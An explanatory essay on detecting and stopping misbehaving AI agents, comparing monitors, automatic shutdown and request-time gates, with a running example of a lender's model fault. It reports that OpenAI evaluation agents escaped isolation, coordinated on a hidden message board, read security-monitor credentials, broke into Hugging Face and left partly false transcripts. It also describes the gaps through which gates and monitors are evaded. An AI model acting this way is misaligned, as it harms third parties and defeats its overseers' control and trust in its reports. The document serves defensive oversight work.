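In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR later found that some of the agents' transcripts from this incident were partly false. The break-in happened during an internal evaluation of the models' cybersecurity skills, which OpenAI was running in an environment meant to be isolated, without some of the safeguards it uses for customers.

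OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several earlier signals:

| Date | Signal or event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July 5 incident |
| June 27 | A security tool sent an alert, which responders traced to an evaluation | On-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was not required |
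| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of an internal software service, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it, then resumed the evaluations on July 7 |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None from OpenAI, which did not yet know |
| July 19 | A security tool sent an alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems | Responders began stopping the evaluation that day |
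| July 20 | Responders found evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | OpenAI informed Hugging Face, blocked the evaluation and cut network access |

The first signal came about 46 days before the intrusion, so the main problems came after detection. In May, the information did not reach the people who needed it. On June 27, an alert reached on-call staff, who let the evaluation continue. They may have found the alert easy to dismiss because an evaluation of hacking skills produces activity that looks like hacking. On July 5, OpenAI contained the damage it had found but did not understand how the agents were working together. The agents had internet access again by July 8.

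The July 19 alert came at 12:03 UTC, eight days after the intrusion began. It concerned OpenAI's own systems, and at the time nothing connected it to Hugging Face, which had publicly disclosed an intrusion on July 16. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI reported shutting down all work involving that family of models by July 23, but found and stopped one more version on July 29.

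Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that the company missed some of the warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but writes "should have" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day. "Should have" seems right at least for July 5, when responders knew that agents had taken over an internal service.

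Hugging Face also had trouble combining its signals. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to an AI-assisted system that connected separate warnings. But according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a secondary account of the company's later report, several security tools produced signals during the attack and nobody raised their priority as they should have. The intrusion took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day.

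### OpenAI's new response times

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. When a monitor finds concerning activity, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page somebody at any hour. If the responders can't confirm within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

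The pause rule is the more important change because it reverses the default. The evaluation continued on June 27 because staff saw no need to stop it, whereas under the new rule they would need a reason to let activity continue after it triggered a severe alert. If notification and decision each took the full 30 minutes, staff would order a pause an hour after the alert. On July 19, the first stops came five and a half hours after the alert. An hour is still a long time for fast-moving agents, and at the lender's batch rate it would result in 1,800 wrong scores.

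OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is retrospective. The monitors did not run on these evaluations, and OpenAI used the investigation's findings to make them better at recognising this kind of behaviour. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate with the estimate, so it's hard to know how many other alerts the team would have had to handle that day. An earlier page would have helped only if the responders had acted on it, which they did not do on June 27.

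OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes four automated layers before a human response: probes that read a model's internal activity, a model that acts as a reviewer, an investigative agent, and an automated investigation. Layers like these can spare people many false alarms if each one forwards only the cases it flags as suspicious. But missed cases also add up across layers. If each of four layers independently forwards 90% of the real cases it receives, only about 66% of all real cases will reach people.

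### Automatic shutdown

An operator can remove the notification and decision delays by letting the monitor stop the system automatically. OpenAI describes fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as its end goal. Whether this makes sense depends on how often the alerts are wrong and how much harm a needless stop does.

If the fault causes $500 of harm an hour, as assumed earlier, and an engineer would take until 02:52 to end it, a monitor that pauses the batch after one failed reading, at 02:15, prevents 37 minutes of harm, or about $308. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the monitor also makes about 86 needless pauses for each necessary one. Pausing automatically is then worthwhile only if a needless pause costs less than about $3.60.

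If the monitor waits for a second failure, it pauses the batch at 02:20 and prevents about $267 of harm. But needless pauses are now less common than real ones, so automatic shutdown is worthwhile if a needless pause costs less than about $310. The lender could easily meet this condition at night, when a paused batch can catch up later. During the day, a pause would leave loan officers and their customers waiting, so the lender might prefer to page somebody first.

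A delayed shutdown is a good compromise. The monitor pages the engineer at 02:15 and pauses the batch at 02:25 if nobody has responded. If the engineer sleeps through the page, the lender would get at most 390 wrong scores. The delay also gives an engineer who is awake time to cancel a false alarm before it interrupts the batch. OpenAI is working on a similar system that would end an evaluation if the people paged don't respond within a short time.

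The automatic action should be safe even if the alert is wrong or the cause is unknown. Pausing new work or removing an agent's permission to send payments usually qualifies. Switching to an earlier version is riskier, as Knight found when it removed its new code. If the lender's monitor loaded the previous model after a failed reading, it might load the same outdated file that caused the fault.

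Shutting down some AI systems can cause harm. A hospital that relies on an AI system to watch for deteriorating patients needs a replacement, such as extra staff, before it switches the system off. Automatic shutdown also lets an attacker interrupt a service by causing false alarms. An agent that can reach the shutdown controls may be able to disable them, so they need to be kept as separate from the agent as the monitor's signing key is.

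Restarting needs a rule as well. OpenAI resumed its evaluations two days after the July 5 alert, when it had repaired the service but did not understand the agents' behaviour. Its new response plan will specify who can approve a restart. The lender should resume its batch only after a new reading shows the right model in memory and somebody has found out how the wrong one got there. Otherwise, the next deployment could load the wrong model again.

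## Blocking at request time compared with continuous monitoring

Even a monitor that shuts a system down automatically can act only after a reading fails its check. For the lender, that means 90 wrong scores by 02:15. A request-time gate holds each request until a check has finished, so it can stop the first harmful one. But it does nothing between requests and checks only the requests that reach it.

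### How a gate handles one request

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, an October paper on checking AI agents as they run, uses the example of an agent that responds to computer incidents. The agent can collect diagnostics, save a checkpoint, repair a system and send a report outside the company. When it tries to make a repair, the gate handles the request in five steps:

1. Hold: software around the repair tool intercepts the call before it has any effect.
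2. Select: the gate passes each checker only the information it needs. The repair checker receives a history of approvals and checkpoints, but not the text of any report.
3. Check: each checker returns a verdict, which can be permit, reject, inconclusive or error. The repair checker permits a repair only if there was an approval within the last six recorded steps and a checkpoint within the last three.
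4. Decide: a policy combines the verdicts. In Ferrando's tests, one rejection was enough to block a call.
5. Act and record: the software runs the tool or suppresses the call, and records the outcome.

A gate's decisions depend on the information it receives. Ferrando tested requests to send reports, each of which needed an approval for its own incident. With full information, the gate blocked all six unsafe requests and permitted both safe ones. When the gate no longer received the incident's identity, an approval for one incident let the agent send a report about another. When it received the reporting calls but not the approvals, it refused both safe requests. The sequences were scripted, so these results show how a gate can fail but don't measure how often it does.

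The lender's gate on officers' requests is similarly limited because it receives the officer's identity and the query, but no information about the model. If the outdated file had still been in use at 10:00, the gate would have let every authorised officer query it.

How a gate combines its checks also affects what it blocks. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) compares two policies for a gate that decides whether a coding agent may write to a file. One requires every check to pass. The other adds up weighted warnings and refuses when the total reaches a threshold. With weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6, an action that triggers only the most serious warning scores 0.45 and goes ahead. In a set of constructed cases, the weighted policy with these settings let through 56 of the 63 actions that the gate should have blocked, while the policy requiring every check to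 pass let through none. For yes-or-no warnings, the weighted policy is equally strict only if its threshold is no higher than its smallest weight, because any single warning is then enough to refuse.

Checking a tool call adds delay. In Ferrando's test, a guarded call took 0.30 milliseconds with no checkers, 0.57 with one and 1.17 with eight. These checkers returned an answer immediately, so real ones would add their own delay.

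Son (2026) built a gate into the core of an experimental operating system, where an agent can't simply switch it off, and reports the resulting delay in *Governed MCP*. The rule-based checks and the log entry take about 11 microseconds per call. A language model then takes 358 milliseconds to judge whether the call is dangerous. The model handles one call at a time, so the gate can process about 2.8 calls a second. The lender's batch, which scores one application every two seconds, could tolerate this, but a company running hundreds of busy agents on one such machine could not.

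### When the checker fails

A checker can crash, time out or return no clear verdict. A gate that "fails open" then lets the request through, while one that "fails closed" refuses it. Son's gate fails closed, so if its language model has not loaded or has locked up, the gate refuses every tool call on the machine until the model recovers.

Zabolotnii applies the same rule to missing evidence. In one example, an agent prepares a medication order from an out-of-date medication list. The gate refuses the order until the agent refreshes the list, and then requires a clinician's approval. If no qualified clinician can respond before the deadline, the gate holds or cancels the order rather than letting it go through automatically.

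Refusing by default when the checker is unavailable prevents an obvious attack, which is to crash the checker and then act freely. But it also means the whole system stops whenever the checker does. If the checker is unavailable 0.1% of the time, the gate will refuse everything for about 43 minutes in every 30 days.

Google Cloud had a much worse experience in June 2025. Its Service Control software checks incoming requests against quotas and other policies. On May 29, Google added code for extra quota checks, according to its incident report, quoted by Willison (2025). The faulty part would run only after a policy change, so Google's gradual rollout never triggered it. At about 10:45 AM Pacific time on June 12, such a change reached the policy tables, and Service Control began to crash.

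Google first reported that the outage lasted three hours, in a notice reproduced in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025). Google restored most regions within two hours by bypassing the quota check. It later promised to make Service Control fail open, according to the report on Ventrata's status page. Google also acknowledged that some customers' monitoring ran on Google Cloud and failed at the same time.

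Failing open makes sense for a quota check, because letting a few customers exceed their allowance for an hour would do far less harm than a global outage, but it would be a poor choice for a gate on an agent's payments. Refusing requests can also cause serious harm. Zabolotnii warns of delayed medical care, denied services and unequal access to scarce reviewers.

An operator can compare the cost of delaying an action to check it with the expected harm of leaving it unchecked. In the earlier example, a fault puts the wrong model in use for 40 minutes every 30 days, or one minute in 1,080. The harm is $500 an hour during the fault, or about 28 cents per wrong score. The expected harm of one unchecked score at a random moment is therefore about a fortieth of a cent.

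Overnight, an application can wait at almost no cost, so the gate might as well refuse when the checker is down. During the day, keeping an officer and a customer waiting costs far more than a fortieth of a cent, so failing open looks better, provided the checker's failures are unrelated to the model's. If one bad deployment can both load the wrong file and crash the checker, a crash is evidence of a fault in the model, and the expected harm from failing open could approach the full 28 cents.

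### Why refused attempts belong in the record

When a gate blocks a request, it prevents the effect, but the attempt still happened. Ferrando therefore distinguishes a history of attempts from a history of completed effects. Confusing the two histories can make a gate refuse safe requests.

If a checker enters a permanent "violation" state whenever an agent makes an unapproved request, and the gate blocks everything while the checker is in that state, the agent can do nothing more after one refused request, even with proper approval. Resetting the checker after each refusal causes a different problem, because the reset may erase the record of an approval or withdrawal that the next decision depends on.

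In Ferrando's solution, the gate checks whether the current request is safe given the effects completed so far, while the audit record keeps every attempt. In one test, the gate blocked a report that contained a secret and later permitted a public report from the same agent. The list of completed effects included only the public report, but the audit record also included the refused attempt.

Investigators need a record of refused attempts because a series of refusals may be the first sign that an agent is looking for a way around the rules, or that a checker has started rejecting legitimate work. If the lender's gate refused 1,200 applications overnight, the lender would also need the list to score them later.

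A log can easily omit refusals caused by a broken checker. Son describes a log entry for every decision, but in the published algorithm, if the language model is unavailable, the gate returns its refusal before writing an entry. If the software follows the algorithm exactly, an outage that blocks every agent would look like a quiet period in the log.

### The argument that monitors cannot prevent harm

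McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, makes the strongest case for gates. The two boundaries are around what a system can do and what its rules cover. Anything the system can do that its rules don't cover is a risk. For example, an agent may have tools for email, database queries and web browsing, with a filter that checks outgoing email. The agent can fetch private data from the database and send it out by opening a web address that contains it, so the data never passes through the filter.

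McCann argues that adding a monitor does not solve this problem. A monitor that only observes can detect a harmful action after it happens but cannot prevent it. A monitor that can block actions is "no longer a monitor", because it has become part of the boundary that controls them.

Small gaps in coverage also add up. Suppose a monitor covers 99% of the ways in which an agent can act, and each action independently has a 1% chance of falling outside that coverage. The chance that at least one of 100 actions does so is

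1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

After 1,000 actions it is 99.996%. Agents can easily take that many actions in one task.

McCann's remedy is to build the system so that the agent's code can't act directly. The code can only describe an intended action, such as "send this email", which a single gate then performs or refuses. Every action the system can take must pass through this gate. McCann proved this property for one such design, among a set of 454 computer-checked theorems. In a speed test, the median time was 0.23 milliseconds with the gate and 0.24 without it, so the gate added no measurable delay.

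The design also avoids a limit set by Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no method can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour follows a given rule. The gate checks one described action, so it doesn't have to predict what the whole program will do.

This argument is convincing for irreversible actions, such as a large payment to the wrong account. Even for the lender, which can correct most of its mistakes, the monitor let through 90 wrong scores that a suitable gate could have stopped.

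The 63% figure is the chance that at least one action goes unobserved, and most unobserved actions may be harmless. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, independently of whether the monitor covers it, the chance that at least one of 100 actions is both harmful and unobserved is only about 0.1%. But an agent that is trying to avoid the monitor will not choose its actions at random, and once it finds the uncovered route, it can use that route every time.

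### How gates miss harmful actions

McCann compares a monitor that covers 99% of actions with a gate that covers all of them. But a gate that covers 99% has the same chance as the monitor, 63%, of missing at least one of 100 actions.

Complete coverage is hard to achieve. Son counted 59 routes by which software could reach the experimental operating system's functions. Six of these, including routes for storing data and sending messages, reached protected resources without passing through the gate. Microsoft says its filter checks the prompts and replies of models on its Azure service, but not those of audio models such as Whisper. The company separately monitors for patterns of misuse.

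A gate can also approve a dangerous request. In a test with 101 tool calls, Son's gate let through 7 of the 37 dangerous ones and refused 9 of the 64 harmless ones. If each dangerous call had the same 19% chance of getting through, independently of the others, at least one of ten would get through about 88% of the time.

Zabolotnii found a similar weakness in the coding gate when a model from another company wrote new test cases after reading the gate's rules but not its code. The gate let through 16 of 62 harmful actions, after excluding cases it was never meant to catch and two faults in the test setup. The 16 included seven disguised passwords and eight ways of switching off software tests. A well-tuned weighted score let through exactly the same cases, because both policies rely on the checkers' warnings and no checker flagged these actions.

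McCann's design does not solve this problem, and McCann acknowledges that a gate will enforce a bad policy as written. A gate can determine exactly whether an agent has permission to make a payment, but not whether the invoice is genuine. In the lender's case, the batch has permission to score every application, so a gate that checks only permission would approve all 1,200 wrong scores.

Ferrando proves that a gate keeps all completed actions within a safety rule if four conditions hold:

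- Every action passes through the gate.
- Nothing relevant changes between the check and the action.
- The checkers reject every action that would break the rule.
- A rejection or a failed check always blocks the action.

The lender's gate on officers' requests fails the first condition because the batch doesn't pass through it. The lender could also put a gate on deployments to compare each new model file with the approved list. This gate would have refused the outdated file at 02:12 and prevented the incident. But it would not help if an engineer copied a file straight onto the server, or if a safeguard crashed without anybody making a request.

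### Problems that no single request reveals

Some failures appear only across many decisions. Marín and Chaudhary give two examples in *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (April 2026), a paper on adaptive governance of AI agents.

An attacker might make five transfers of $4,800 to the same account within 30 minutes. Any transfer of $5,000 or more needs a second person's approval, so a gate that checks each transfer separately allows them all. A gate that keeps a record of earlier transfers can add them up and block the fifth. Keeping this record therefore removes part of the advantage that monitors have over gates, at least for actions that pass through the gate.

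In the second example, an AI agent that pre-approves loans processes 500 applications, 12% of them from a minority group. At first, it refuses 12% of applicants in every group. No individual refusal breaks a rule, but as the agent adjusts its own thresholds, the refusal rate for the minority group rises steadily to 38% while the rate for everyone else stays at 12%.

The paper compares two ways to detect a difference between the groups' refusal rates. A reactive test checks whether the difference is statistically significant, and would first give a positive result at about application 408. Continuous tracking follows the size of the difference and acts when it exceeds a target, which happens at application 300, about 108 applications earlier.

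Marín and Chaudhary calculated these results by putting assumed numbers into their equations. They did not run the system, simulate individual applicants or measure detection rates. The refusal rates rise in a straight line, whereas a real lender's rates would fluctuate.

The comparison also isn't entirely fair. At application 300, the significance test gives a p-value of 0.152, which means that a difference at least as large would appear by chance about 15% of the time if the agent treated both groups equally. The reactive test gives a positive result only when the p-value is below 0.05. Much of the 108-application lead may therefore come from accepting weaker evidence, which would also cause more false alarms. With a threshold of 0.16, the reactive test would give a positive result at application 300 too.

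A fairer experiment would compare the two methods' delays at the same false-alarm rate, as the earlier calculations for cumulative sums did. Without such a test, the 108 applications only illustrate what tracking might gain. Still, finding this kind of bias requires comparing decisions across groups, which a gate that judges one application at a time can't do.

Even a gate that keeps a long history of requests can miss changes in the system's state. If somebody swaps the lender's model file while no applications are being scored, the gate receives no new request to check. A monitor can find the wrong file before anyone uses it.

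### Five designs for the lender

The table compares five designs on the night of the fault, assuming that every check works as intended.

| Design | Wrong scores prevented | What it detects | What it records | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate on officers' requests | None | Nothing | Officers' queries and its decisions | A short delay for each query |
| Gate that checks the model file before every score | All 1,200 | The wrong file, at the first attempt to use it | Every attempt to score, with the decision | A check for every score, and a halt if the checker fails |
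| Hourly monitor | None | Nothing | Good readings at 02:00 and 03:00 | 24 readings a day |
| Five-minute monitor that can stop the batch | 1,110 | The wrong file, at 02:15 | Good and bad readings, including in idle periods | 288 readings a day, and some needless stops |
| Gate that requires a good reading less than five minutes old | 1,110 | The wrong file, at 02:15, or a dead monitor within five minutes | The monitor's readings and every attempt to score | The monitor's costs, and a halt whenever the monitor fails |

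The gate on officers' requests does not protect the batch, but it is enough if the lender is worried only about misuse by officers, such as looking up applicants without permission.

The gate that checks the model file is the best of the five at preventing wrong scores. It suits actions that are hard to undo, provided the check is fast. At a gigabyte a second, computing the digest of a 2 GB file takes two seconds, the full interval between applications in the batch. With a larger model, the gate would have to reuse a digest computed when the service loaded the file, and ensure that the service couldn't load another file without a new digest.

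This gate's log can show only that the file changed between the last permitted attempt and the first refused one. During the batch, attempts are two seconds apart, so the log dates a change to within two seconds. But the batch ends at 06:00, and somebody could swap the file at 06:30 and restore it before the first query from an officer, leaving no trace in the log. No applicant would receive a wrong score, but the lender would not learn that somebody could replace its model unnoticed.

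The hourly monitor is enough for faults that last for hours and do little harm in that time, such as a slow rise in missing data, but not for a 40-minute fault like this one.

The five-minute monitor limits the damage to 90 wrong scores in this case, and to 150 if the file changes just after a good reading. This is enough if the lender can correct the scores before it sends out any decisions. The monitor also records the state of the model while nobody is using it, which neither of the first two gates does. But it can't stop anything if it fails, so the lender also needs liveness records and somebody to respond when those records stop.

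### A gate that requires a recent good reading

The fifth design addresses that weakness by making the batch depend on the monitor. Before each score, the gate looks up the monitor's latest record for the scoring server. It permits the score only if the record has a valid signature and contains a passing reading less than five minutes old.

The good reading from 02:10 is valid until 02:15. The next reading fails, so the gate closes at 02:15 after 90 wrong scores, the same number as with the monitor that stops the batch. If the monitor crashes at 02:11, it can no longer stop the batch, which might produce all 1,200 wrong scores before anyone responds. The gate still closes at 02:15 because it has no newer reading.

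If the limit and the interval between readings are both five minutes, a good reading that arrives two seconds late will make the gate refuse requests for two seconds. The lender could avoid this by extending the limit to six minutes and having the gate close immediately when a failed reading arrives. The file change would still cause only 90 wrong scores. If the monitor stopped just after a good reading and the file changed at the same moment, there would be at most 180.

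Even a recent record can be out of date if the context or policy has changed since it was made. Zabolotnii tested 18 scripted sequences in which an agent's circumstances changed between a check and an action. A gate that kept accepting old evidence after a change of context or policy made the wrong decision in five of them. The full design, which ties each approval to the exact versions the reviewer saw, made no wrong decisions. Zabolotnii wrote both the rules and the expected answers, so the test shows that the design is consistent but not that it is reliable in use.

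The lender can apply this idea by making every deployment cancel the current good reading. The 02:12 deployment would then close the gate immediately, and the next reading would fail and keep it closed, so there would be no wrong scores. Changing the file outside the deployment system would not cancel the reading, but the five-minute limit would still apply.

The gate also acts on the monitor's mistakes. If somebody forgets to add a new model to the approved list, every reading fails and the lender cannot score anyone until somebody fixes the list. This design therefore works best when running without a monitor is unacceptable and a pause does little harm, as with the overnight batch.

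*The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) describes a design that combines a gate with continuous monitoring. The gate withholds an AI system's proposed action and sends the case for verification if the checker is too uncertain or if people have audited too few similar cases. Separately, a team of people or AI agents monitors the deployed system for drift and new kinds of failure. The checker receives small, signed updates based on the team's findings, so the operator doesn't have to retrain the system that proposes the actions. Malomgré and Simoens have run the design in two demonstrations but have not yet tested whether it makes a deployed system safer.

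The lender would do best with a gate that checks the model file before every score and a separate monitor that runs every five minutes. The gate would have prevented all 1,200 wrong scores, and the monitor would cover the hours when nobody is scoring applications. If the file is too large to check before every score, the lender should use the gate that requires a recent good reading and have each deployment cancel the previous reading.
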